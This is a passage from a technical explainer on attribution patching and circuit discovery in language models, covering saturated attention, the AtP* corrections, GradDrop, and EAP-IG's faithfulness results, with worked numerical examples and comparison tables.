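It also brings the estimate closer to a different experiment, which patches clean activations into the corrupted run. The two experiments can give different results for redundant components, as in Nanda's logic-gate example. Kramár and colleagues found that their method did notably worse when tested against this reversed patching on the IOI task, and they had no satisfactory explanation. They weren't using KL, but their result is a reason not to treat the two directions as interchangeable.

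Averaging the gradient along a path is more accurate. Hanna and colleagues pointed out that EAP-IG makes KL usable because the KL gradient is nonzero at the blended inputs along the path. They used five points, which takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP. The fifth point is the clean prompt, so with KL it contributes nothing.

The table compares these options in the two-token example, with five evenly spaced points on a straight path for the average:

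| Metric | True change | Clean slope | Corrupted slope | Five-point average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4.60 | −4.60 | −4.60 | −4.60 |
| Log probability | −0.68 | −0.05 | −2.30 | −0.47 |
| Probability | −0.49 | −0.05 | −1.15 | −0.38 |
| KL divergence | 0.64 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.43 |

The averages are still too small because the points include the flat clean end but not the steep corrupted end.

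Another version of the average moves the activations inside the model from their clean to their corrupted values, instead of blending the embeddings. Hanna and colleagues found that this performed about as well as EAP-IG but takes more compute as the model gets deeper. *SAGE* (2024), a paper on evaluating sparse autoencoders (networks that split a model's activations into more interpretable features), describes such an average as a way to handle zero gradients, then adopts a "clean-corrupt" method that takes less compute, on the grounds that it performs comparably. If that method averages only the gradients at the two ends, as the name suggests, then with KL the clean gradient is zero, so the average is half the corrupted score and ranks the edges in the same order.

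Zhang and Wang's second-order correction recovers the quadratic term, but takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. They normally reserve it for components with a high warning ratio, and they treat the ratio as infinite when the first-order estimate is zero. With KL, this rule flags every component, and each needs a separate calculation because the matrix of second derivatives must be multiplied by that component's own change. Patching a component directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact divergence, so the correction has no advantage over patching for KL on the clean prompt.

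## Saturated attention in Pythia-12B

Using a logit difference as the metric removes the flat region at the model's output, but the softmax inside each attention head can also be flat. To see how much this harms attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues compared its scores with those from exhaustive activation patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two causes of false negatives, saturated attention and effects that cancel. Their method, AtP*, adds a correction for each.

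### One key and a sigmoid

Take one query and the raw scores aⱼ that it gives to the positions it can attend to. Replacing the key at position t changes only aₜ, so the other scores combine into a constant,

c = ln Σⱼ≠ₜ exp(aⱼ).

The attention weight on position t is then

w = exp(aₜ) / (exp(aₜ) + exp(c)) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = aₜ − c.

The attention weight w on position t is the sigmoid, or logistic function σ(x), of the gap between that position's score and the combined score of the other positions. Its slope is w(1 − w), as for the probability of one of two tokens, so it is close to zero when w is near 0 or 1.

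Suppose the gap is 6 in the clean run, and patching in the corrupted key lowers it to −2. The weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at the clean value is 0.0025, so the linear estimate for a change of −8 in the gap is −0.02. The slope at the corrupted value is 0.105, which gives an estimate of −0.84.

The weights on the other positions together gain exactly what position t loses, so their total is just as flat. Patching the query changes all the attention scores at once and doesn't generally reduce to a single sigmoid, but if one position has nearly all the weight, the query also gets a small attribution score.

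This example seems to favour Nanda's original direction of patching, which takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt. Other gaps give different results:

| Clean gap | Corrupted gap | True change in weight | Estimate from clean slope | Estimate from corrupted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 | −0.84 |
| 6 | −6 | −1.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0 | −6 | −0.50 | −1.50 | −0.01 |

In the second row, both ends are saturated and neither slope reflects the change. This could happen to a name mover head if the corrupted prompt repeats the other name, since the head may then attend just as sharply to a different position. In the third row, the clean slope gives an estimate three times the true change, and the corrupted slope gives one close to zero.

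The table also assumes that the two runs differ only in the patched key. In a real corrupted run, the query and the other keys usually differ too, so the gap there differs from the one produced by patching a single key into the clean run. Reversing the direction therefore changes both which components the gradient misses and which experiment it approximates. Averaging the slope along the path is more reliable. With five evenly spaced points, as in EAP-IG, this gives an estimate of −0.78 for the first row.

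### Recomputing the attention weights

Kramár and colleagues compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps that follow, so they never approximate the softmax linearly.

For a query, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the query q′.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the keys kⱼ and the attention weights wⱼ.
3. Combine q′ with the clean keys to get the patched weights, w′ = softmax(q′·k₁/√d, q′·k₂/√d, …).
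4. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight in the clean run, and add up the results.

The score is therefore

score(query) = Σⱼ (w′ⱼ − wⱼ) · ∂M/∂wⱼ.

A key needs one more sum because every query at its own or a later position can attend to it. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight that query i gives to position j, and w′ᵢⱼ the same weight after replacing key t. Then

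score(key t) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (w′ᵢⱼ − wᵢⱼ) · ∂M/∂wᵢⱼ.

Done naively, this takes on the order of T³ operations per head for a prompt of T tokens, since each of T keys changes the weights of up to T queries over up to T positions. The sigmoid provides a shortcut. If replacing key t changes its raw score by Δ, its new weight is

w′ₜ = σ(ln(wₜ / (1 − wₜ)) + Δ).

The other weights keep their proportions to one another, so they all change by the same factor. Writing gⱼ for the gradient with respect to weight j, one query's contribution simplifies to

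(w′ₜ − wₜ) / (1 − wₜ) × (gₜ − Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ).

The sum in the last bracket is the same for every key, so it only has to be computed once per query. This reduces the computation to about T² operations per head, a thousandfold reduction for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

To continue the example, suppose the gradient is 3 for the weight on position t and 1 for the weights on all other positions. Moving 0.88 of the weight away from t changes the metric by −0.88 × (3 − 1) = −1.76, which is also the corrected score. Ordinary attribution patching gives −0.04. The formula for the corrected score divides by 1 − wₜ, which is tiny when attention is saturated, so Kramár and colleagues' algorithm uses logarithms to avoid numerical errors.

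The correction covers only the softmax that directly follows the patched query or key. The gradient still approximates every later layer, including the softmaxes in later heads. Value vectors and head outputs don't pass through their own head's softmax, so the correction doesn't change their scores.

### Checking against exhaustive patching

Kramár and colleagues needed the true effect of every component to find out which ones the gradient missed. They studied attention and MLPs separately. For attention, they scored each head's query, key, value and output vectors at each token position. For MLPs, they scored each neuron at each position, using its value after the activation function. Patching a neuron before or after this function has the same effect, but using the later value means the gradient has one fewer nonlinearity to approximate.

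Patching every neuron at every position of a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla would take 2.7 billion forward passes. The experiments therefore used smaller models and mostly single prompt pairs, with log probability as the metric.

One prompt pair tested factual recall by giving a city and asking for its country, with Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the corrupted one. For this pair, Kramár and colleagues plotted the true rank of each attention component in Pythia-12B against its estimated rank. Ordinary attribution patching gave low ranks to many important components, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these considerably changed an attention weight, as one would expect if the clean weight was saturated. Recomputing the attention weights removed most of the false negatives. This improvement is stronger evidence for saturation than the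 size of the weight changes, because the correction alters only the softmax step.

To compare methods, they measured the cost of verified recall, which is the total compute, in forward passes, for two stages. A researcher first computes the estimates, then patches components one at a time in descending order of estimated effect until the K components with the largest true effects have all been patched. Suppose K is 10, and a method ranks nine of these components in its top 20 but the tenth at 5,000. Finding nine takes at most 20 patches, but finding all ten takes 5,000. A false positive adds only one patch, so the measure mainly penalises false negatives.

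The alternatives to attribution patching were:

- patching components in random order;
- patching random subsets and estimating each component's effect from the results;
- patching fixed blocks of components, then searching the blocks with the largest effects;
- repeating the block search at several levels, from large blocks to small ones.

Attribution patching beat all of these, and AtP* improved on it. AtP* still missed a few components, which increased the compute it needed for complete recall but mattered much less for 90% recall.

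The IOI and city prompts might make a gradient method look more effective than it is, because the prompts in each pair differ in little more than the relevant detail. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a pair of unrelated text fragments from a large training corpus, one about a festival and the other about rules and regulations. Attribution patching and AtP* were only somewhat less effective on this pair. This suggests that their success doesn't depend on closely matched prompts, although one random pair is weak evidence.

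They also used 120 IOI prompt pairs built from six names, and 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an". Attribution patching again did well, particularly with the recomputed weights on the IOI set.

These results concern the order in which a method finds components. Kramár and colleagues didn't report how close the estimated effects were to the true ones, or check whether the top components matched circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. All the models came from the Pythia family.

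### When opposite effects cancel

A component can also get a score near zero when no function is flat. Its output affects the logits directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. Suppose patching a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but makes the indirect effect 10% too large in magnitude, the score is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is 90% below the true total.

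The correction for this is called GradDrop. It sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, scores every component again, and repeats this for each of the model's L layers. It then combines the absolute scores:

GradDrop score = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σₗ |score with layer l dropped|.

The divisor is L − 1 because a component always scores zero when its own layer is the one dropped.

Suppose the model in the example has ten layers, and the whole indirect effect passes through layer 7. Dropping layer 7 leaves only the direct effect, for a score of 1.00. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other eight gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 0.08) / 9 = 0.12, which is close to the true effect of 0.10 only by luck. With 40 layers, it would be (1.00 + 0.38) / 39, or about 0.035. That is still three and a half times the original score of 0.01, which may be enough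 for a researcher to notice the component. GradDrop is therefore better for ranking components than for measuring their effects.

It needs L backward passes, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results, but no additional forward passes. Because of this upfront computation, AtP* can do worse in summary comparisons than attribution patching with recomputed weights alone, even when it finds components that the simpler method misses.

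To test whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided each component's direct effect by its total effect. The ratio is 10 in the example, and a large value indicates that an indirect effect cancels most of the direct one. On the city prompt, the three worst false negatives among neurons that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect to cancel, but two indirect paths with opposite signs could produce the same error. GradDrop can separate those paths too. These three neurons illustrate the mechanism, but three neurons on one prompt are too few to show how common it is.

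Averaging over prompts makes GradDrop less useful, because the cancellation depends on the prompt pair. If a component's true effect is 0.10 on each of ten pairs, and its score drops to 0.01 on only one, the average score is still 0.091. Kramár and colleagues averaged absolute scores, which also prevents positive and negative effects on different prompts from cancelling. Averaging is less likely to correct errors from saturation, since a head that always attends sharply to one position is saturated on every prompt.

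They accordingly suggested using both corrections for a single prompt pair. For many prompts, they suggested using only the recomputed weights for attention components and recommended ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

GradDrop can also raise the score of a component when later layers compensate for its removal. Activation patching shows a small effect in these cases of self-repair, so a low score isn't an error by the standard used in these experiments.

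### How large a missed effect could be

Even with both corrections, components with low scores may still be important, so Kramár and colleagues proposed a statistical bound on their effects. Each trial simultaneously patches a random subset of components, with each component included with a small probability p, such as 0.01. Subtracting the mean effect of the subsets without a component from the mean effect of the subsets with it gives an estimate of that component's individual effect.

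Suppose there are 10,000 trials with p = 0.01, and the effects of the subsets have a standard deviation of 0.2. A given component is in about 100 subsets, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.2²/100 + 0.2²/9,900) = 0.020.

If the observed difference is 0.01, a one-sided test at 99% confidence rules out an effect larger than 0.01 + 2.36 × 0.020 = 0.057 in size. Repeating this for every component outside the top K and taking the largest limit gives the overall bound. The test needs no adjustment for the number of components, because the bound can be wrong only if some component has a larger effect and that component's own test failed to detect it.

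In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues applied this check to the components outside the top 1,024. In one case where AtP* had missed a large effect, sampling revealed it fairly early. In another, where no large effect remained, the bound kept tightening as they added samples. The check saves the most compute on a set of prompts because each trial can use a different prompt pair, whereas verifying 1,024 components directly takes 1,024 patches per pair.

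The bound depends on two assumptions. The test assumes the subset effects are roughly normally distributed and not skewed, which tended to be true when Kramár and colleagues inspected them. The estimate assumes the effect of patching a subset is close to the sum of its members' individual effects. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for each one is off by p times the sum of its interactions.

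That error is small when p is small, but then the method can't detect redundancy. If patching two redundant heads together changes the metric by 1, the expected estimate for each head is only 0.01 at p = 0.01. The bound therefore applies only to the effects of patching components one at a time, and the remaining components may still matter in combination.

### What later methods kept

The experiments scored individual components, but EAP scores edges. In GPT-2 small, 20,880 of the 32,491 edges lead into a query or a key, so saturated attention could affect nearly two-thirds of the edge scores. Kramár and colleagues worked out how to extend their method to edges. They kept the recomputed attention weights and added a similar step for MLPs that recomputes the activation function exactly. They left out GradDrop because edge scores already separate many of the effects that cancel within a component's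 total.

The attention correction takes more computation for edges. Patching a whole query changes it in one way, but each edge into the query changes it differently and so needs its own softmax calculation. For short prompts, this multiplies the computation needed to score edges into queries and keys by (T + 1)/2, where T is the number of tokens, or by 8 for a 15-token prompt. This is still much faster than patching every edge, but slower than EAP. Kramár and colleagues derived these compute requirements but did not test how well the edge version finds circuits.

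*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a similar calculation in building circuits whose edges connect specific token positions. It computes what a head would output after patching one query, key or value, then approximates the effect of that output on the metric. If this approximation uses the clean gradient, the result for queries and keys is the same as with recomputed weights, because a head's output is linear in its attention weights when the values are fixed.

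Path averaging seems to have become the more common remedy. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for finding and testing circuits, recommends EAP-IG as the default. It also includes "atp-gd", presumably attribution patching with GradDrop, but lists it among its research methods, which the developers have validated only on GPT-2 and IOI.

The clearest later test of GradDrop found little benefit. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied MLP neurons in the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B. They used either ordinary or GradDrop scores to choose a few hundred neurons per layer for exact patching, and kept the gradient estimates for the rest. The table gives the remaining error as a percentage of the total true effect:

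| Task | Error, ordinary ranking | Error, GradDrop ranking | Seconds per layer, ordinary | Seconds per layer, GradDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.292% | 1.286% | 2.61 | 3.46 |
| Factual recall | 1.725% | 1.721% | 1.29 | 2.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% | 1.67 | 2.62 |

This comparison doesn't test the attention correction, since neurons have no queries or keys. It is also a hard test for GradDrop, which is meant to find a few badly underestimated components. Correcting one neuron hardly changes an error summed over the 14,336 neurons in a layer, and the ordinary ranking already included nearly all of the ten largest effects.

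Zhang and colleagues proposed a different correction, in which they patch a representative sample of 64 neurons, take the median error of the gradient estimates, and add it to the estimate of every unpatched neuron. This lowered the error on IOI to 0.952%. However, a neuron with a large effect and a score near zero gets the same small adjustment as the others, so the method improves the estimates overall without necessarily recovering the false negatives.

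Zhang and Wang used their finding about downstream curvature to criticise AtP* more directly for correcting only the nonlinearity next to the patched component. In GPT-2 small, for example, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest effect on the IOI task, but attribution patching ranks it 27th because it underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4. Recomputing attention weights, as AtP* does, wouldn't change the score of a head's output. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction raised the head to 12th.

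Their evidence against local corrections is weaker for attention than for the network as a whole. They tested a correction based on the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function, which AtP* does not use, and they left AtP* out of their main comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail. Their results also suggest that the nearest nonlinearity can matter a good deal. The second-order correction reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons patched before their activation function, but by only 2–7% for neurons patched after it. Because the rest of the network is the same in both cases, much of the error that this correction removes seems to come from the activation function.

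## A subject-verb agreement circuit that was pruned to nothing

Kramár and colleagues judged attribution patching by how well it ranked individual components. Hanna and colleagues instead evaluated the circuits built from its scores, and found that some of EAP's circuits for one task in GPT-2 small had no edges left after pruning.

In the subject-verb agreement task, the model should continue a clean prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are" or "have". The corrupted prompt changes "keys" to "key", which calls for a singular verb. The metric is the total probability of verbs that agree with the clean subject minus that of verbs that don't. Over 2,000 examples, it averaged 0.16 on clean prompts and −0.16 on corrupted ones, so a circuit with metric m has a faithfulness of (m + 0.16) / 0.32.

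EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, pruning removed every edge. Even at 1,000 edges, pruning left only 807 in the EAP circuit, compared with 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence as the loss.

### How one low score empties a circuit

Consider a small model with an input embedding, a first MLP (MLP 0), two attention heads A and B, and the logits. The estimates in this table are correct for every edge except the last:

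| Edge | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| B → logits | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A → B | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| MLP 0 → A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| MLP 0 → B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| embedding → A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| embedding → MLP 0 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

Suppose the circuit is limited to four edges. Using the estimates, the greedy search picks the edges in the first four rows. MLP 0 then has no incoming edge, so pruning removes it and its two outgoing edges. This leaves A without an incoming edge, so pruning removes A too, and then B. Using the true effects, the search would have picked the edge from the embedding to MLP 0 as its fourth, and all four edges would have survived.

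A fifth edge doesn't help much. The search adds the edge from the embedding to A, so pruning now leaves a path from the embedding through A and B to the logits. This circuit is no longer empty, but it carries only 0.05 of the total effect of 0.75. EAP's circuits between 200 and 1,000 edges may also have carried little of the effect without being empty.

In GPT-2 small, the embedding has 445 outgoing edges: three to each of the 144 heads, one to each of the 12 MLPs and one to the logits. The greedy search only adds edges into nodes that already connect to the logits, so any edge from the embedding would have completed a path that pruning keeps. Since pruning emptied the 200-edge circuit, the search can't have added any of those 445 edges. Hanna and colleagues also found heads without incoming edges when they simply kept the highest-scoring edges, so the search rule isn't the only cause.

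The other methods avoided this collapse by giving a high score to the edge from the embedding to MLP 0. Researchers often think of MLP 0, the first MLP in GPT-2 small, as an extension of the embedding because it processes each token's vector before most other components read it. If the circuit leaves out this edge, MLP 0 receives the embedding of "key" during the faithfulness test, even though the prompt contains "keys". Every later component that reads MLP 0's output then gets information about the wrong subject.

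Hanna and colleagues say the missing edge probably explains the poor faithfulness, but they don't trace its low score to a particular flat function. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared estimated with true effects on 30 agreement prompts in a different model, Pythia-70M. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients improved these estimates considerably. The metric was the difference between the log probabilities of two verb forms, which equals the difference between their logits, so a flat softmax at the output can't explain the underestimates.

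### Averaging over blended prompts

EAP-IG keeps EAP's change in activation but replaces the gradient on the clean prompt with an average. Let z and z′ be the clean and corrupted token embeddings, and let L be the loss, which is the metric multiplied by −1 (or the KL divergence). The score is

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · (1/m) Σₖ gₖ(v), for k = 1 to m,

where gₖ(v) is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v when the model runs on the embeddings z′ + (k/m)(z − z′).

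With m = 5, the procedure for one prompt pair is:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output u′ of every node.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store every u.
3. Blend the two sets of embeddings, with clean shares of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.
4. Run the model forwards and backwards on each blend, and store the gradient at the input of every node.
5. Average the five gradients at each node and take the dot product with u′ − u for each incoming edge.

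In the cabinet example, only the subject differs, so the blends change only the vector at that position. At k = 2, that vector is 40% "keys" and 60% "key". No English word has this vector, so the method blends embeddings instead of text.

At m = 1 the only point is the clean prompt, and the method reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues tried nine larger values, from 2 to 50, on three tasks. Two points gave unfaithful circuits on Greater-Than, but all the larger values they tried gave similar, high faithfulness. They chose five to leave a margin. Sundararajan and colleagues had needed at least 20 points for an accurate integral. Hanna and colleagues suggest that fewer may be enough here because clean and corrupted prompts may be much closer together than an image and a black screen, or because an accurate integral may not matter much for finding circuits.

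Later papers don't always use the same points. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) runs k from 0 to m − 1, which includes the fully corrupted prompt and leaves out the clean one. With five points, the two versions share four. When the loss is KL, this version avoids wasting a point on the clean prompt, where the gradient is zero.

### Blending embeddings or activations

EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change u′ − u, which would be correct if the activation moved in a straight line. Only the embeddings move that way, so the score of an internal edge isn't an exact path integral, even with infinitely many interpolation points.

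Suppose an input x is 0 in the corrupted prompt and 1 in the clean one, an activation is u = x², and the metric is u². Patching u lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. The slope of the metric with respect to u is 2u. Moving u evenly from 0 to 1 gives an average slope of 1, which matches the true effect. EAP-IG moves x evenly instead, so u is only 0.25 at the halfway point, and the average slope is ⅔. EAP uses the slope at the clean value, which is 2. EAP-IG is closer than EAP here, but as points are added it converges to ⅔ rather than 1.

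Seth and colleagues state that EAP-IG satisfies completeness, but as this example shows, the property doesn't carry over from input features to internal edges.

Marks and colleagues instead keep the prompt clean and set a node's output to a mixture of its clean and corrupted values, then average the gradient over ten mixtures. If we apply this to edges and use enough mixtures, the scores of all edges leaving a node add up to the exact effect of patching that node. This is because the node's output adds directly to the input of every later node, so the gradient with respect to the output is the sum of the gradients at those inputs. Each edge's score can still differ from the effect of patching that edge alone.

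The drawback is that one run can't blend two nodes if one feeds into the other. In GPT-2 small, the embedding, the 12 attention blocks and the 12 MLPs each need separate runs. With five points for each of these 25 groups, the method takes 125 forward and backward passes, compared with five for EAP-IG. GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, needs 485. There is no reason to compute an exact integral for each edge, because that takes several passes per edge and patching the edge gives the exact answer in one.

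AutoCircuit, a software library by Miller and colleagues, blends all nodes in the same run to save time. Each node's output becomes a mixture of its corrupted value and the value it currently computes, which already depends on the mixtures from earlier nodes. In a chain of five nodes that simply copy their input, if each node mixes 80% of its current value with 20% of its corrupted value, the final output is 33% clean. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, also applied every patch partially in the same run. They used this method on Mamba, a recurrent language model, and searched for the smallest set of edges that kept 85% accuracy.

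Hanna and colleagues compared these variants on all six of their tasks. EAP-IG matched the slower method of Marks and colleagues, and it did better than AutoCircuit's version on every task except IOI. It beat a much simpler method, which averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts with no blends in between, only on subject-verb agreement. So on most tasks, most of the improvement over EAP seems to come from including a gradient at a point other than the clean prompt.

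Agreement may be harder for this two-ended average because the clean and corrupted prompts mirror each other. If the model strongly favors a plural verb when the subject is "keys", it probably favors a singular verb just as strongly when the subject is "key", so the function could be flat at both ends and steep in between. This symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because prompts about capitals and countries have it too, and the two-ended average worked there.

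### Results on six tasks

The full comparison covered these tasks in GPT-2 small, with the average metric for clean and corrupted prompts in the last two columns:

| Task | Clean prompt | Corruption | Metric | Prompts | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" | third name replaces second "John" | logit difference | 1,000 | 3.80 | 0.03 |
| Gender-Bias | "The nurse said that" | "man" replaces "nurse" | logit difference | 986 | 0.88 | −3.22 |
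| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | start year ends in 01 | probability difference | 1,000 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| Capital-Country | "Tirana, the capital of" | another capital | logit difference | 190 | 6.12 | −6.72 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "key" replaces "keys" | probability difference | 2,000 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other" | item from another category | probability difference | 198 | 0.21 | −0.07 |

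In Gender-Bias, the metric measures a stereotype as the preference for "she" over "he". In Hypernymy, the model has to name the category, such as "gems". This is hard for GPT-2 small, so Hanna and colleagues kept only the prompts on which it had a probability difference of at least 0.1.

They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 edges if none of those was faithful. The circuits built from true patching effects went through the same search and pruning, so any difference between them and gradient-based circuits that used the same metric must come from the scores.

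| Task | EAP and EAP-IG | Circuits from true patching effects |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | both level off near 0.6 | quickly exceed 0.8 |
| Gender-Bias | both exceed 0.8 | better, but only up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits | no clear advantage |
| Capital-Country | EAP-IG ahead by at least 0.2 at every size | no clear advantage |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP at zero until 1,000 edges, EAP-IG far ahead | far ahead of EAP |
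| Hypernymy | EAP-IG far ahead, EAP only halfway at 2,000 edges | below EAP-IG with KL |

IOI is the clearest case in which errors in the gradient scores reduce faithfulness, and EAP-IG doesn't correct them. The faithfulness gap appeared with logit difference as the metric but not with KL divergence, so it depends on the choice of metric as well as on how the method estimates the scores.

The hypernymy task gave the opposite result. EAP-IG with KL as the loss found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges, while neither of the two circuits built from true patching effects was fully faithful at that size. Hanna and colleagues warned that the EAP-IG circuit might perform well because it leaves out important heads that work against the correct answer.

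The faithfulness score doesn't reflect this. The full model's metric on this task is 0.28 higher on clean prompts than on corrupted ones. Suppose that helpful components contribute 0.40, harmful ones contribute −0.12, and these effects are additive. A circuit with 70% of the helpful effect and none of the harmful components gains 0.28, for a perfect faithfulness of 1. A circuit with 80% of both gains only 0.224, for a score of 0.80, even though it describes the model better. This is only a possibility, because selection by absolute score should keep harmful components.

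There is also a less worrying explanation. If Hypernymy relies on redundant heads, EAP-IG may have found some that single-edge patching misses.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison of EAP and EAP-IG in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, using 100 prompts per task. EAP-IG was better wherever they could see a difference. EAP's total failure on subject-verb agreement didn't recur, but they didn't test very small circuits, where EAP had failed most severely.

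### Does EAP-IG estimate patching better?

The obvious explanation for these results is that EAP-IG gives more accurate estimates of each edge's patching effect. Hanna and colleagues had the true effects for GPT-2 small, so they could check this, and the evidence was mixed:

- EAP-IG's average error was usually slightly smaller than EAP's, but not on every task, and the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves.
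- EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower.
- EAP was better at reproducing the order of all the edges, as measured by Kendall correlation.
- EAP-IG's highest-scoring edges matched the true ones better only for roughly the top 50. Further down the ranking, it had no general advantage.

These measures disagree because they give different weight to the few edges that matter. Pearson correlation depends heavily on the largest values. Kendall correlation counts every pair of edges equally, and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs. Only 0.3% of these pairs include an edge from the top 50. Likewise, an error of 0.5 on one crucial edge raises the average error by only 0.000015.

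An example with five edges shows how a method can do worse on Kendall correlation and still find the edge that matters:

| | True effect | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Edge 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Edge 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Edge 4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Edge 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Pearson correlation | | −0.69 | 0.998 |
| Kendall correlation | | 0.2 | −0.2 |

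Method 1 ranks the four minor edges correctly but puts the important edge last, while Method 2 identifies the important edge but ranks the minor ones in reverse order.

Similarly, on subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits of about 250 edges or more overlapped more with the circuits from true patching effects than EAP-IG's did, but their faithfulness was still poor. Overlap with manually found circuits was just as misleading. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero. For Greater-Than, the equivalent circuit reached 51%. EAP's success at recovering published circuits, which Syed and colleagues had reported, therefore doesn't show that its circuits are faithful.

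So the simple explanation is too broad. Hanna and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG correctly scores the edges critical to performance, though its ranking isn't more accurate overall. That conclusion fits the agreement task, where the edge into MLP 0 made such a difference, but it doesn't explain Hypernymy, where even perfect estimates gave a less faithful circuit. One could test it directly on the agreement task by replacing EAP's score for the MLP 0 edge with its true effect and rerunning the search. If the circuit became faithful, the other errors in EAP's scores would hardly matter.

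### Current use

Researchers still regularly use EAP-IG. *Beyond Patching* uses it as a baseline on twelve tasks, *MINAR* (2026) adapts it to graph neural networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an extension that finds circuits for individual prompts.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, used EAP-IG with m = 5 to edit facts in language models. After an edit, a model may correctly name a country's new prime minister but still give the old one's party when asked which party the prime minister leads. Zhao and colleagues ran EAP-IG on such multi-step questions, kept the highest-scoring edges (4,000 in GPT-2 Large), and fine-tuned only the parts of the model in the resulting circuit. On a benchmark of 3,000 edits, GPT-2 Large then answered 50.4% of the multi-step questions correctly, compared with 24.1% after unrestricted fine-tuning.

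Missing edges matter less in this use than in a faithfulness test. The circuit only has to indicate which parts to train, and the full model still answers the questions, so a missing edge can't cut off the input as it did in the agreement circuits.

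## Flat stretches on the integration path in the indirect-object task

The model's gradient may be close to zero at some of the blended prompts that EAP-IG averages over. Zhang and colleagues, who developed EAP-GP, examined this for a single edge in the IOI task. With five points on the straight path, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths, and the edge's score changed only in the middle three-fifths. The IOI metric is the logit difference, so a flat softmax at the output can't be the cause.

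Zhang and colleagues define a saturation region of an edge from u to v as a part of the integration path where the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input stays close to zero. They argue that points in these regions make the score respond too little to changes in the activation, which leads to unfaithful circuits. EAP-GP replaces the straight path with one meant to bend away from such regions, and in their main IOI comparison it raised faithfulness from 62.4% to 80.1%. This large gain doesn't show that saturation regions were the problem. One edge out of 32,491 is weak evidence of how common they are, and a saturation region doesn't by itself make the score wrong.

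### What a flat stretch does to the average

Suppose moving an activation from 0 to 1 raises the metric by 1. The metric stays constant over the first and last fifths of the path and rises evenly in between, with a slope of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. The average slope over the whole path is 0.6 × 1/0.6 = 1, and multiplying by the change in the activation gives a score of 1, which matches the metric's actual increase. The flat parts contribute nothing to the score because the metric doesn't change there. If we averaged over only the sloped part, the score would be about 1.67, which is too high.

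The error comes from approximating the integral with a few points. EAP-IG uses five, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In this example, two lie on the slope and two lie on its corners. The score is 0.67 if both corners count as flat and 1.33 if both count as sloped. So flat ends of the length Zhang and colleagues describe lower the score by at most a third, provided the rise between them is even.

A steeper rise makes things worse. Let the metric at position α on the path be the sigmoid σ(40(α − ½)), which goes from almost 0 to almost 1 and makes three-quarters of its rise between 0.45 and 0.55. If f is its value, its slope is 40f(1 − f). At 0.4 and 0.6 the slope is 0.71, and at the other three points it is practically zero, so the five-point score is (0.71 + 0.71)/5 = 0.28. The second column below moves the centre of the sigmoid from 0.5 to 0.6, where one of the five points lands on the steepest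 part:

| Evenly spaced points | Score, centre at 0.5 | Score, centre at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

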